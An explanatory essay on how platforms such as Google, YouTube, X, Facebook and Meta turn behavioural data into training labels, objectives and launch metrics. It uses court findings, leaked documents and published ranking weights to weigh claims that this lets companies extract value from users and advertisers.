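# How platform behavioural data shapes AI training objectives and commercial incentives

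## Behavioural data, training objectives and economic surplus

Behavioural data are records of what people do with a service or device, such as the links they click, how long they watch a video, what they ask a voice assistant or type to a chatbot, and their heart rate overnight. The companies behind these products use many of these records to train machine learning models. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to improve a quantity called the training objective. For a model that predicts clicks, the objective might be how closely its predictions match what people clicked.

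Critics argue that training AI on platform behavioural data steers systems toward taking economic value from their users, while defenders say the data mostly makes services better. Both sides can cite the same click as evidence, so it helps to know how platforms use clicks.

### From a click to a revenue target

If someone searches for "waterproof boots", clicks the third result and comes back eight seconds later, the search company's servers log the query, the time, the results shown and their order, the click, and how long the person was away.

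Before a model can learn from a log entry, an engineer has to decide what the entry means and turn it into a label, usually a number. The simplest rule assigns 1 to a click and 0 to no click. A stricter rule assigns 1 only if the visitor stayed for thirty seconds, and a shop might assign 1 only for a purchase. All of these rules treat behaviour as implicit feedback, a sign of preference that the user did not set out to give.

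The training objective uses the label to score the model's prediction. A common choice for click prediction is log loss. If the model gave a click the probability p and the click happened, the penalty is −ln p; if it didn't happen, the penalty is −ln(1 − p). A model that gave the boots page a 20% chance of a click receives a penalty of about 1.61 when the click happens. At 60%, the penalty would have been 0.51. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty over a very large number of entries. Log loss rewards only accuracy, so a model scores just as well for correctly predicting that nobody will click. The company pushes for more clicks afterwards, when it sorts items by predicted probability or by a ranking score that adds up several weighted predictions.

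Before releasing a new model, a company usually shows it to some users and keeps the old version for others. It then decides whether to release the change by comparing the two groups on a launch metric, such as time spent, return visits or revenue. In *Computer Mediated Transactions*, Hal Varian (2010), Google's longtime chief economist, reported that the company ran 6,000 experiments on web search in 2008, which led to 450 to 500 changes, and that its ads team ran a similar number. By 2016, Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year (IMF, 2016). If only about one experiment in twelve or thirteen leads to a change, the launch metric has a great deal of influence over the product, even if no model was trained on it.

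The launch metric serves the company's revenue target. In search advertising, click prediction affects revenue almost directly. Advertisers pay per click, but the company has limited page space to sell, so it ranks ads by multiplying each bid by the predicted chance of a click. An ad with a $2 bid and a 1% chance is worth 2 cents per showing, so it loses to one with a 50-cent bid and a 6% chance, which is worth 3 cents. Varian compares the predicted click rate to an exchange rate between the clicks that advertisers want to buy and the space that publishers want to sell. Errors in that rate lose money. Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard Business School professor emerita and prominent critic of this business, quotes researchers at Microsoft's Bing in *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* (2019), a chapter of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. They wrote in 2017 that a 0.1% gain in the accuracy of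 click prediction would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. The connection to revenue is looser for ordinary search results. Better results may bring people back, and people who come back see more ads.

A profit motive can enter at any of the four steps after the log entry, so "the data shapes the objective" can mean several things. Engineers may train on clicks only because clicks are plentiful and survey answers are scarce, without anyone thinking about money. Somebody may choose purchases as the label because purchases bring in revenue. A company may train for a harmless objective, such as accurate predictions, but release whatever increases time spent, and after a year have a product that holds people longer than they would like. And sometimes a manager with a quarterly target puts a fourth ad on the page, which a rule about training data would not prevent because training is not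 involved.

### Who ends up with the value

Consumer surplus measures a buyer's gain from a purchase as the most they would have paid minus the actual price. Surplus extraction is a shift of value from users or sellers to the platform through prices, attention, fees or steered choices.

A hypothetical platform sells lamps that cost it $20 each. Three shoppers would pay at most $50, $40 and $25. If the platform charges everyone the same price, it earns the most at $40, when two of them buy. It then uses their browsing history to show each shopper a lamp that suits them better, which adds $10 to the most each would pay. Finally, it uses the same history for personalised pricing, which means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them, and sets each price $2 below that shopper's limit.

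| | Most each would pay | Price | Shoppers' surplus | Platform's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | $50, $40, $25 | $40 | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| Better matching | $60, $50, $35 | $40 | $30 | $40 | $70 |
| Matching and personalised prices | $60, $50, $35 | $58, $48, $33 | $6 | $79 | $85 |

The data created $35 of value, but the shoppers' total surplus ended $4 lower than at the start and $24 lower than in the middle row. Not every shopper lost. The one with the lowest limit had no lamp at the start and now has one, with $2 of surplus, while the keenest shopper's surplus fell from $10 to $2. The result doesn't depend on personalised prices. After the better matching, a single price of $50 would raise profit to $60 and return the shoppers' total surplus to $10.

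A platform can reduce its users' surplus without charging them. Suppose someone would pay up to $10 a month for a social feed without ads, but gets it free with ads they would pay $3 to remove. Their surplus is about $7. If the platform adds ads until they would pay $6 to remove them, the surplus falls to $4. Varian acknowledges that an advertiser who pays only for clicks has no direct reason to limit how often an ad appears, and that too many ads take up users' attention, so the platform has to monitor ad quality as well.

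Using operational records for a second purpose is also older than the web. American Airlines conceived its Sabre reservation system in 1953 to automate bookings. Varian recounts that by its release in 1960, people had seen that it could also reveal patterns in how passengers booked, and that booking records from systems of this kind later helped airlines charge different prices for similar seats.

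### Zuboff, Varian and their critics

In Google's first years, Zuboff writes, the company used the by-products of searching (phrasing, spelling, dwell times, click patterns, location) to improve search. She calls this the behavioural value reinvestment cycle and does not object to it. Google's founders had warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers, but after the dot-com crash of April 2000 frightened investors, they told a small ads team to find more revenue. The company then began using its logs to predict who would click on which ad. Zuboff uses the term behavioural surplus for data that is collected beyond what a service needs and used to predict and influence behaviour. This surplus consists of data and is unrelated to the dollar figures in the table.

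Zuboff's most telling document is a patent application that three Google computer scientists filed in 2003 for building user profiles to target ads. It describes inferring a profile from a person's actions and from data about other users, even when the person had supplied nothing. A patent shows what engineers had in mind, but a company may never use what it patents. Zuboff also credits behavioural surplus with the growth of Google's revenue from $86 million in 2001 to $3.5 billion in 2004. That claim is harder to accept as it stands, because in the same years Google's traffic was growing and it was adapting an advertising auction from a rival, Overture. The revenue figures cannot separate these causes.

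Zuboff's more ambitious claim is that companies move from forecasting behaviour to modifying it, because predictions sell better when they are more certain, and steering people makes their behaviour more certain. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, counts the 2016 Trump campaign among the achievements of "remote behavioral actuation". She argues that companies also look for new sources of data in the physical world. If her theory is right, revenue targets determine what companies record in the first place.

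In *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, Varian (2019) describes much the same process as Zuboff but sees it mostly as improvement. He recounts that Google had no data when it began work on voice recognition, so it offered a telephone directory that people could talk to. A caller said "Joe's Pizza, University Avenue, Palo Alto", the system offered a number, and what the caller did next, such as ringing it, became a training signal. The example could also fit Zuboff's account, since Google offered the service to get the data. But callers got a useful service, and the system learned quickly.

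He also doubts that accumulating data gives a company an unbeatable advantage, because returns to data diminish. A classifier of dog breeds improves with more photographs, but by less each time. In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, error rates fell for years while the number of training images stayed fixed, so the improvement must have come from better algorithms, hardware and expertise. These examples favour his argument, though, because a photograph's label stays accurate. Records of people's interests go out of date, and a company with more users keeps getting fresh ones.

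Varian argues that charging different prices can bring in buyers whom a single price shuts out, often people on low incomes, like the third lamp shopper. He cites work by DellaVigna and Gentzkow on food stores, which found that uniform pricing leaves shoppers in the poorest tenth paying about 0.7% more than they would under flexible pricing, and those in the richest tenth about 9% less. This finding concerns prices that vary between stores, so it doesn't show what happens when a seller knows the individual. In his 2010 lecture he also drew on a model he had built with Alessandro Acquisti, in which firms can extract only limited surplus from sophisticated consumers and have to offer enhanced services to justify higher prices. He adds an extreme case that depends almost entirely on competitors being free to enter the market. With perfect price discrimination and free entry, profits fall to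 zero and consumers receive all the benefit.

Several of Zuboff's critics on the left think she has misdescribed Google. One, reviewing her book in New Left Review, objects to the word "surplus". Using data does not use it up, and the same click can train both the search ranking and the ad predictor, so there is no point at which the needs of the service end and an excess begins. This seems right for the boots query. The two uses differ in the labels, objectives and metrics applied after the query is logged. The objection is weaker for data that a company would collect only to sell ads, where "surplus" still has a definite meaning.

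Her claims about control have fared worse. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, concluded in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020) that behavioural advertising had at most a small effect on what people do. The most significant study claiming a positive effect found one additional purchase for about every 7,700 people targeted, and other researchers argued that even this overstated the effect, because the experiment had not randomly assigned people to ads. Kapczynski grants that such studies were few and that the techniques would improve. New Left Review points out a limit that better techniques cannot remove: shoppers have finite incomes, so a guaranteed sale for one advertiser leaves less for the others.

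A platform with little control over individuals can still be very profitable, however. At one extra purchase per 7,700 people, a campaign that reaches 100 million people produces about 13,000 extra purchases. A platform can therefore take value from users, through crowded pages or higher prices, without being able to make any particular person do anything. The claim that platforms extract value from users is also better supported than the claim that they control users' minds.

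Kapczynski's larger complaint is that Zuboff's book hardly mentions monopoly and inequality, though at the time Google handled 89% of American searches, and Google and Facebook had taken 63% of online advertising spending in 2017. The writer Cory Doctorow focused on monopoly in his own reply, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), and doubted that the companies manipulate people as well as they claim to. The security technologist Bruce Schneier blames both monopoly and surveillance in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). Competition is a more promising remedy if the problem is monopoly, because competitors with similar data should push down prices and ad loads, making the good outcome Varian describes a little more likely. If the problem is surveillance, more competitors may just mean more companies collecting data.

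*Economies of Surveillance*, a review of Zuboff's book in the Harvard Law Review, faults her for saying little or nothing about the benefits people get from these tools. It also points out a largely implicit assumption in her argument: she doubts that people's choices are a good guide to their welfare. Training on clicks serves users almost by definition if clicks show what they want, but their stated preferences, or what they say they want when asked, may differ from what they click on. In that case, a system could raise engagement (likes, replies, time spent, return visits) while leaving people worse off, and the click logs would not show it.

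### What different kinds of evidence can show

Court exhibits, engineering papers and released code show which label a company used, what its model's objective was and sometimes which metric decided a launch. They seldom show how the system affected users. Measuring that requires experiments that compare people given a different feed or chatbot with people who kept the old one, and the results may not apply to other products or longer periods. Economic models, such as one by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors on when better data helps or harms users, show what could follow from a set of assumptions, but researchers still have to check whether those assumptions hold. Market data on prices, revenue and what people would pay to keep a service comes closest to showing who gained, although a rise in profit rarely reveals whether the label, the objective, the launch metric or an extra ad on the page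 caused it.

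## Search: what court records show about training on clicks

In 2002 Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, published a way to train a search engine on its own click logs. Engineers had mostly been getting training data by paying people to read pages and grade how well they matched a query, which was slow and expensive. Clicks were nearly free but hard to interpret, because someone who clicks a result has usually read only its title and a line or two of summary.

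Joachims treated clicks as comparisons. If someone searching for "waterproof boots" clicks the third result, they have probably seen the first two summaries and passed over them, because people mostly read down the page. The click suggests that the third page looked better than each of the two above it, though it doesn't establish that the page is good. Each of these two comparisons becomes a training example. The model gives every page a score, and training penalises the model when the clicked page fails to outscore a skipped one by a set margin. With a margin of 1, and scores of s₃ for the clicked page and s₁ for the skipped one, the penalty is max(0, 1 − (s₃ − s₁)). Joachims tried this on a small search engine that combined results from several others. After a couple of hundred training examples, it served its group of users better than Google did.

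Clicks are a skewed sample, though. Results near the top get more of them partly because many people never look further down, an effect called position bias. In a later eye-tracking experiment, Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped the top two results for some participants, who still tended to click whichever came first. So a model that learns from raw click counts will tend to reproduce the search engine's existing order. The comparison method has the opposite fault. It can only push pages up, because a person who clicks the top result hasn't skipped anything.

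The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which Joachims, Adith Swaminathan and Tobias Schnabel adapted to search clicks in 2017. They assumed that a click requires two things: the person sees the result, and then finds it relevant. In symbols,

P(click) = P(seen in that position) × P(click if seen).

Dividing each click by the chance that the person saw the result leaves only the second term. Suppose 100 people run the same search. All of them see the top result and 30 click it, while only 20 see the fifth result and 10 click it. The top result gets three times as many clicks, but only 30% of the people who saw it clicked it, compared with 50% for the fifth. After weighting, each click on the top result counts as 1 ÷ 1.0 = 1 and each click on the fifth counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, so the top result scores 30 and the fifth scores 50.

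Servers don't log where people look, so engineers have to estimate how many saw the fifth result. One way is to show the same result in different positions to randomly chosen users. If it gets 30 clicks per hundred searches at the top and 6 in fifth place, about a fifth as many people look at fifth place as at the top. The estimate affects which result should rank first. If 40 people had seen the fifth result instead of 20, only a quarter of them would have clicked it, and the top result would deserve its place.

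Weighting also magnifies random error. With 100 searches, the fifth result's score of 50 has a standard error of about 15 points, against less than 5 for the top result, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 searches, the errors shrink to about 1.5 and 0.5, leaving no real doubt about which page people prefer. A search engine that receives a query often can therefore learn things about it that a smaller rival can't.

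### What Google does with its logs

A central question in *United States v. Google* was how much that advantage matters. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results. Google did this by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it their default search engine. In September 2025 Mehta decided on remedies in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which restates many of the 2024 findings and adds new ones from a second round of testimony.

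The District Court found that Google uses data from users "[a]t every stage of the search process". The company uses these data to decide which websites to crawl and how often, organise its index, keep results fresh, rank them, and run experiments on new features. Google employees described the value of clicks much as Joachims had. One wrote in an internal document that each search gives Google feedback that "this search result is better than that one", and that learning from such feedback was "perhaps the central way that web ranking has improved for 15 years".

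Three systems came up repeatedly in the testimony. Navboost is essentially a giant table of which web results people clicked for which queries, and a witness called it a "memorization system". Glue extends the table to everything else on the results page, such as maps and images, and its data include the user's location and device, what the user hovered over, and how long they stayed on the page. RankEmbed is a deep-learning model that matches queries to pages by meaning, so it can find a good page that lacks some of the words in the query.

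Google has far more click data than Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It trained Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, an amount that Bing would need more than 17.5 years to collect. Michael Whinston, an economist testifying for the plaintiffs, analysed 3.7 million distinct phrases that people had typed into the two search engines over seven days. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both. Over a year, more than 38.7% of Bing's queries were ones that people had searched fewer than 100 times. With so few searches, as in the example above, a search engine can't reliably tell from clicks on that query alone whether its fifth result should be first.

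RankEmbed suggests that the quantity of data isn't all that matters. Google trained it on a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models, and it gave better results, especially on rare queries. The training data combined an undisclosed percentage of 70 days of search logs with scores from human raters, which aren't behavioural data. This fits Varian's argument that better algorithms can substitute for more data. Mehta accepted that returns to user data diminish, but he found that the point at which this happens was "far from established", and that data keep some value beyond it. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, testified that access to Google's data would probably speed up its work on a large index by years. He had reason to rate the data highly because he was asking for it, but the court ordered Google to share the data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors.

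Clicks seem to have played a smaller part in Google's chatbot models. The District Court found that Google does not use click-and-query data to pre-train its base Gemini models, which learn mainly from text. Google had considered doing so but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. It did use "Search data" to train MAGIT, a model that helps write the AI Overviews shown with search results, but the plaintiffs never explained what kind of data this was or how much it mattered. The testimony dates from spring 2025, so it covers only the models of that time.

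There is a similar gap around Chrome, Google's browser. Two exhibits suggest that Google measured a page's popularity partly from Chrome visits, which would mean that people's browsing helped train search even when they weren't searching. Mehta declined to say more because the plaintiffs had offered no testimony on the point. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025), a trade-press article that collected these passages, warns that such statements don't necessarily describe Google Search today. The same caution applies to Navboost. Witnesses described it under oath, which is better evidence than a patent, but Google could have replaced it since then without telling the court.

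### From clicks to ad prices

Mehta described a loop in which more user data improves the search results. Better results attract more users and make searches more profitable, which attracts more advertisers and so brings in more revenue. Google spends that revenue on its product and on default placement, and both bring in more data. Zuboff's distinction between using logs to improve search and using them to sell ads is hard to apply here, because ad revenue pays for the placement that brings in the searches.

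The loop works even if Google trains Navboost only to put the most useful page first. In that case, searchers benefit along with Google, and the losers are rival search engines that can't collect enough data to catch up. So the loop alone is weak evidence that Google takes value from the people whose clicks it records.

The models on the advertising side are tied more directly to revenue. In an exchange quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Closing Argument* (2025), a lawyer asked Google witness Omkar Muralidharan whether the models whose predictions feed into the ad auction are trained on user interaction data, and he answered "Correct". He also agreed that a family of prediction models called LEMs is critical for Google's ads. The lawyers chose these exchanges because they helped the plaintiffs' case, but Google's expert economist, Mark Israel, also accepted that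 more scale improves ad quality, all else being equal.

More accurate predictions can help people see fewer irrelevant ads and help advertisers reach likelier buyers. Google's conduct in its ad auction is harder to defend. The court found that Google had raised the price of text ads using adjustments that employees called "pricing knobs".

Squashing, one of the knobs in the August 2024 opinion, adjusted Google's click predictions. In Google's auction, the winning advertiser pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up. In the earlier example, where a 50-cent bid with a 6% click rate beat a $2 bid with a 1% rate, the winner pays ($2 × 1%) ÷ 6%, or about 33 cents per click. Squashing narrows the gap between a lower predicted rate and the highest one. If Google scores the runner-up as though its rate were 1.1%, the winner pays about 37 cents, or 10% more, for the same click in the same place.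 The adjustment happens after the prediction, so the model that predicts clicks may be as accurate as ever.

Google often raised prices by between 5% and 15% at a time, so that advertisers would attribute the increases to the "noise" of an auction. Google's own surveys suggested that advertisers noticed prices rising but didn't realise that Google was responsible. Google also used the knobs to hit periodic revenue targets, and it did all this largely without losing advertisers. It argued that higher prices reflected better ads. Mehta rejected this, finding that the evidence showed Google "creating higher-priced auctions with the primary purpose of driving long-term revenues". His 2025 ruling requires Google to publicly disclose material changes to its auctions.

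This is a fairly pure case of surplus extraction from advertisers. Its size is unknown. Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021, but the number of searches also grew, and some of the ads were presumably better. When Google argued that the court had to calculate how much of its data and revenue came from illegal conduct, Mehta replied that he had found no case requiring such precision. The court could therefore reach a judgment without estimating what advertisers overpaid or how much of that they passed on to their customers.

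Google used behavioural data to predict click rates, which it needed to run the auction, and its lead in data helped keep out rivals who might have held prices down. But Google could raise prices because advertisers had no comparable alternative, which Mehta blamed partly on the default contracts. He also found "ample evidence that lawful conduct" had helped Google keep its monopoly, including the quality of its search engine, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). The pricing evidence therefore fits Kapczynski's and Doctorow's emphasis on monopoly better than it fits Zuboff's theory that companies profit by making people's behaviour predictable. Google said in September 2025 that it planned to appeal the finding that it had broken the law.

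### Whether searchers lost anything

Searchers would be harmed mainly by worse results or more crowded pages. In 2020 Google studied the effect of letting its search quality fall significantly and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. Mehta cited the study in August 2024 as evidence of monopoly power, since a company with serious competitors couldn't expect to keep its revenue after such a decline.

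The study is worrying, but it concerns what Google could do and is not evidence that Google made search worse on purpose. There is also evidence that search stayed good. A 2021 Apple study found Google's results more relevant than Bing's on all but one of the access points it tested, with an especially strong lead on rare queries, and a Google witness testified that users return whenever the company works on quality. Neither point settles whether searchers would have been better off with more competition, because Google can be better than Bing and still worse than it would have been with stronger rivals. An antitrust court mostly asks whether a company harmed competition, so Mehta never had to weigh what searchers gained from better results against what they lost to ads.

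Emails from early 2019, which became trial exhibits, show executives from Google's search and advertising teams arguing about how to increase the number of searches, which was growing more slowly than planned. Ben Gomes, who then ran search, complained that his team was "getting too close to the money" and objected in particular to treating the number of queries as a goal. He pointed out that Google could easily increase it by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements, because people who don't find what they want have to search again.

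Gomes was describing, and arguing against, a launch metric that would reward failure. The emails alone can't show which changes Google later released because of that metric. In 2024 the writer Ed Zitron used the emails to argue that pressure for revenue had ruined the search engine. Google replied that its advertising systems do not affect the unpaid results. That may well be true, but Gomes was worried about how Google chose which changes to release. Google could keep every ad click out of its ranking models and still release whichever of two models made people search more.

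## Feeds and advertising: what engineering papers and released code show

People open a social media feed without typing a query. The company uses behavioural data to guess what to show them, and it also decides what counts as a good guess. This leaves more room for commercial aims than in search, where results have to bear some relation to what the person typed.

### How a feed is built

Most large feeds work in three stages. The first, candidate retrieval, narrows millions of posts or videos to a shortlist. Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that X, formerly Twitter, gathers about 1,700 posts when someone opens its For You feed. Some come from accounts the person follows. To find others, the platform can use one model to turn the person's history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each post, then pick the posts whose lists best match the person's.

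A larger model then predicts how likely this person is to take each of several actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author. Finally, the platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

ranking score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

The platform puts the highest-scoring items at the top, filters out duplicates and spam, and inserts the ads. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the predictions in this sum can be checked against later behaviour, while the weights are the company's judgment of how much each action is worth.

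Companies have a good reason to rank this way. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) notes that when Meta tried more chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

### How YouTube trained a model on watch time

YouTube's early recommendations relied on click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and around 2011 or 2012 the company switched to watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system YouTube later built around watch time.

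The ranking model still learns from clicks, using log loss, but it weights each clicked video by the time the person spent watching it. Each unclicked video gets a weight of 1.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. A video with a lurid thumbnail gets 100 clicks, and viewers watch for 20 seconds on average. A bicycle repair tutorial gets 30 clicks, and viewers watch for 300 seconds on average. An ordinary click model would predict click probabilities of 10% and 3% and rank the lurid video first.

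With the weights, the lurid video's clicks count for 100 × 20 = 2,000, and its showings without a click count for 900. Log loss is lowest when the model's odds, p ÷ (1 − p), equal the ratio of these two numbers, about 2.2. For the tutorial, the odds are 9,000 ÷ 970, or about 9.3. These odds are close to the average seconds watched per showing, 2 for the lurid video and 9 for the tutorial. In general, if N showings produce k clicks and T seconds of viewing, the model learns odds of T ÷ (N − k). When clicks are rare, this is nearly T ÷ N, the expected watch time. YouTube can therefore rank videos by the model's odds, which puts the tutorial above the lurid video.

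Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two compatible explanations for the switch. One is that watch time is a better sign than a click that people found a video worth watching. The other is that longer sessions leave room for more ads. The tutorial example fits both, since the video helps the viewer repair a bicycle and gives YouTube five minutes in which to show ads.

YouTube trained its recommendation system on watch time and, according to a 2017 blog post, *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)*, also used it to judge live experiments. In 2012 the company set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, which it reached that October. Its engineering chief, Cristos Goodrow, describes this in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). Because training, experiments and the company's target all relied on watch time,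 a video that held people for reasons they later regretted would have looked like a success on all three.

A change in the training objective can affect revenue. Tubi, a free streaming service funded by ads, replaced a click-based loss with one for predicting watch time. Revenue from on-demand video rose by 0.4% and watch time by 0.15%, according to *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems*, an article by Shaped, which sells recommendation software.

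### The weights X published

In March 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Twitter published the weights separately from the code because it changed them too often to keep them there. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75.

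The table scores two posts for one viewer, using only likes, reposts and replies. The first is a friend's holiday photo and the second is a provocative question about parking. The last column uses the weights that X published in August 2026, when it cut the reply weight to 5 and left the other two unchanged.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 | Score, August 2026 |
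|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.188 | 0.145 |
| Parking question | 4% | 1% | 3% | 0.435 | 0.180 |

The viewer is five times as likely to like the photo, but under the 2023 weights the question scores more than twice as high. Replies account for 0.405 of the question's 0.435 points, and a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. Under the newer weights, the question still scores slightly higher. If there were also a 0.1% chance that the viewer would mark the question "Not interested", which had a weight of −43.2 in August 2026, it would lose 0.043 points and fall below the photo.

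Twitter's engineers wrote in their notes on the 2023 formula that they had first set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score. They had since adjusted the weights to improve "platform metrics", which they didn't name. The published weights therefore partly reflected goals that the public didn't know.

Twitter's 2023 code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of between two and four. Narayanan warns that this doesn't mean two to four times the audience, because a score affects reach through a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, so the boost depends on the user and the tweet. But Twitter was still selling a better chance of being seen, which it provided by changing the score after the model had made its predictions.

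### What the 2026 releases changed

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in January 2026 to publish all the code that determines which posts and ads people see. The new system uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from its sister company's Grok-1 model. Engineers previously gave the ranking model thousands of features, such as facts about a post's author. X (2026) states in its guide to the code that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most other hand-written rules. The transformer instead learns from the sequence of posts each person has liked, replied to and shared.

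The January release didn't include the weights, the training data or the finished model, as experts complained in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. One of them, Gregor Wiedemann, argued that the release was in a way less transparent than the old code, because preferences that programmers had once written into the code were now inside a trained model. In May X added a small trained version of the model that outsiders could run. It also added software for placing ads in the feed, although its guide describes no auction.

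X finally published the weights on 13 August, along with much of its filtering code and the code it uses to train and run the model. The Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest list. Sharing a post by copying its link had a weight of 20, following the author 4, clicking on the post 0.4, and clicking a link to another website 0.2. Muting the author had a weight of −58.8, and reporting the post −234.

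X supplied synthetic data for experiments instead of its users' records. Outsiders can therefore study how the system works but can't reproduce the predictions that determine a real person's feed.

The weights are also easy to misread. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), a trade-press guide, described them as points per action, and some users concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes. X clarified the next day that it multiplies each weight by the chance that a particular viewer will take the action, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. For a typical post, then, the chance of a report lowers the score by less than half as much as the chance of a like raises it.

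Inferring a commercial motive from the weights requires the same caution. A company trying to grow would have reason to reward copied links, which bring people to X from elsewhere, and to give little credit for clicks that send people away. But X may have given copied links a high weight only because people seldom copy them, or because copying one is a good sign that a post is worth passing on. To choose between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how often people take each action, and even then they would only be inferring the motive.

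A large change in a weight does not necessarily change the feed much, either. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking system and tested it on posts about the 2024 US election. When they replaced the old weights with those of August 2026, the order of posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995. They used their own prediction model and a single topic, so the effect on X itself could be larger.

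X has kept changing the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user called Mick, covers the code released in early December 2026. By Mick's reading, the weight for "Not interested" had reached −55.72 and the weight for a like had risen to 0.708. The penalty grew by 29% in under four months, but it fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79 because the weight for a like grew faster. The thread also describes new labels that can stop predicted replies from adding to a post's score if the post seems written just to attract them. If that works, the parking question might lose most of its score. Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched this on, because one setting wasn't in the public code.

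Bekavac and Mayer met a similar obstacle when they audited the version of the code that X released in 2025. They worked backwards from the finished feed to find what had produced each decision, and 13 times they reached a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't published. Most of the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. They also found 36 references to settings in old code that no longer ran, which could be mistaken for further gaps.

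### Facebook's points for comments

Facebook never published its weights, but Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked documents that include some of them. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the internal scheme gave 1 point to a like, 5 to an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment, and 30 to a significant comment or message. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the people involved were connected.

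Facebook said it made the change for its users' wellbeing, citing research that talking with friends is better for people than passive scrolling. It also told investors to expect people to spend less time on the site, which is evidence against the view that the company simply maximised time. But the leaked documents show that the company was also worried about its business. People had been commenting and posting less during 2017, and a social network eventually runs short of content if its members stop posting.

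Staff soon warned that publishers and political parties were getting more reach from outrage. One proposed remedy was to stop boosting posts that the model predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook had tried this for civic and health posts, and in 2020 staff suggested extending it. But the score for meaningful social interactions (MSI) had become a launch metric, even for changes meant to reduce harm. An employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing the idea but that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

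Facebook's angry-face reaction shows that such weights can harm users without helping the business. Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. After several reductions, the company cut the reaction's weight to zero in September 2020 and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. According to documents reported by The Washington Post, people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook didn't appear to fall. This suggests that changing one weight can matter more than it did in Li and Gao's simulation. The apparently steady activity also suggests that Facebook had not carefully tuned this weight for profit.

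### How an ad wins a place in the feed

Money enters the calculation openly when a platform chooses an ad. In its guidance to advertisers, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes the winning ad as the one with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The action is whatever the advertiser wants, such as a click, an app installation or a purchase. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a given person is to take that action after seeing the ad. Quality includes whether people hide the ad and whether it uses misleading or sensational language.

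Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 for a purchase and the model predicts a 0.1% chance that this viewer will buy. The expected payment is 2 cents. A diet pill seller bids $8, but the predicted chance of a purchase is 0.3%, so the expected payment is 2.4 cents. The pill ad would win on expected payment alone. If Meta adds 1 cent to the shoe ad for quality and subtracts 0.2 cents from the pill ad because people often hide it, the shoe ad wins with a total of 3.0 cents to 2.2.

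If the winner pays only what it needs to beat the runner-up, the shoe shop pays an expected 1.2 cents, or $12 per purchase. Without the quality term, the pill seller would have won and paid an expected 2 cents. In this example Meta gives up 0.8 cents of immediate revenue to show a less annoying ad. It may earn that back later if fewer people leave or learn to ignore ads. Meta decides how much weight quality gets against revenue, and it doesn't publish that weight.

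To train the model to estimate the chance of a purchase, Meta needs to know who bought things, and most purchases happen on other companies' websites. Shops therefore send Meta records of their sales, either through code on their web pages called the Meta Pixel or directly from their own servers. Meta matches these records to accounts and to the ads that the account holders recently saw or clicked. Each showing of an ad becomes a training example, labelled positive if a purchase followed and negative if none was recorded. The next time the shop advertises, the model is better at finding people who resemble the shop's customers. Each advertiser that shares its data also improves the predictions Meta can offer to other advertisers, including competitors.

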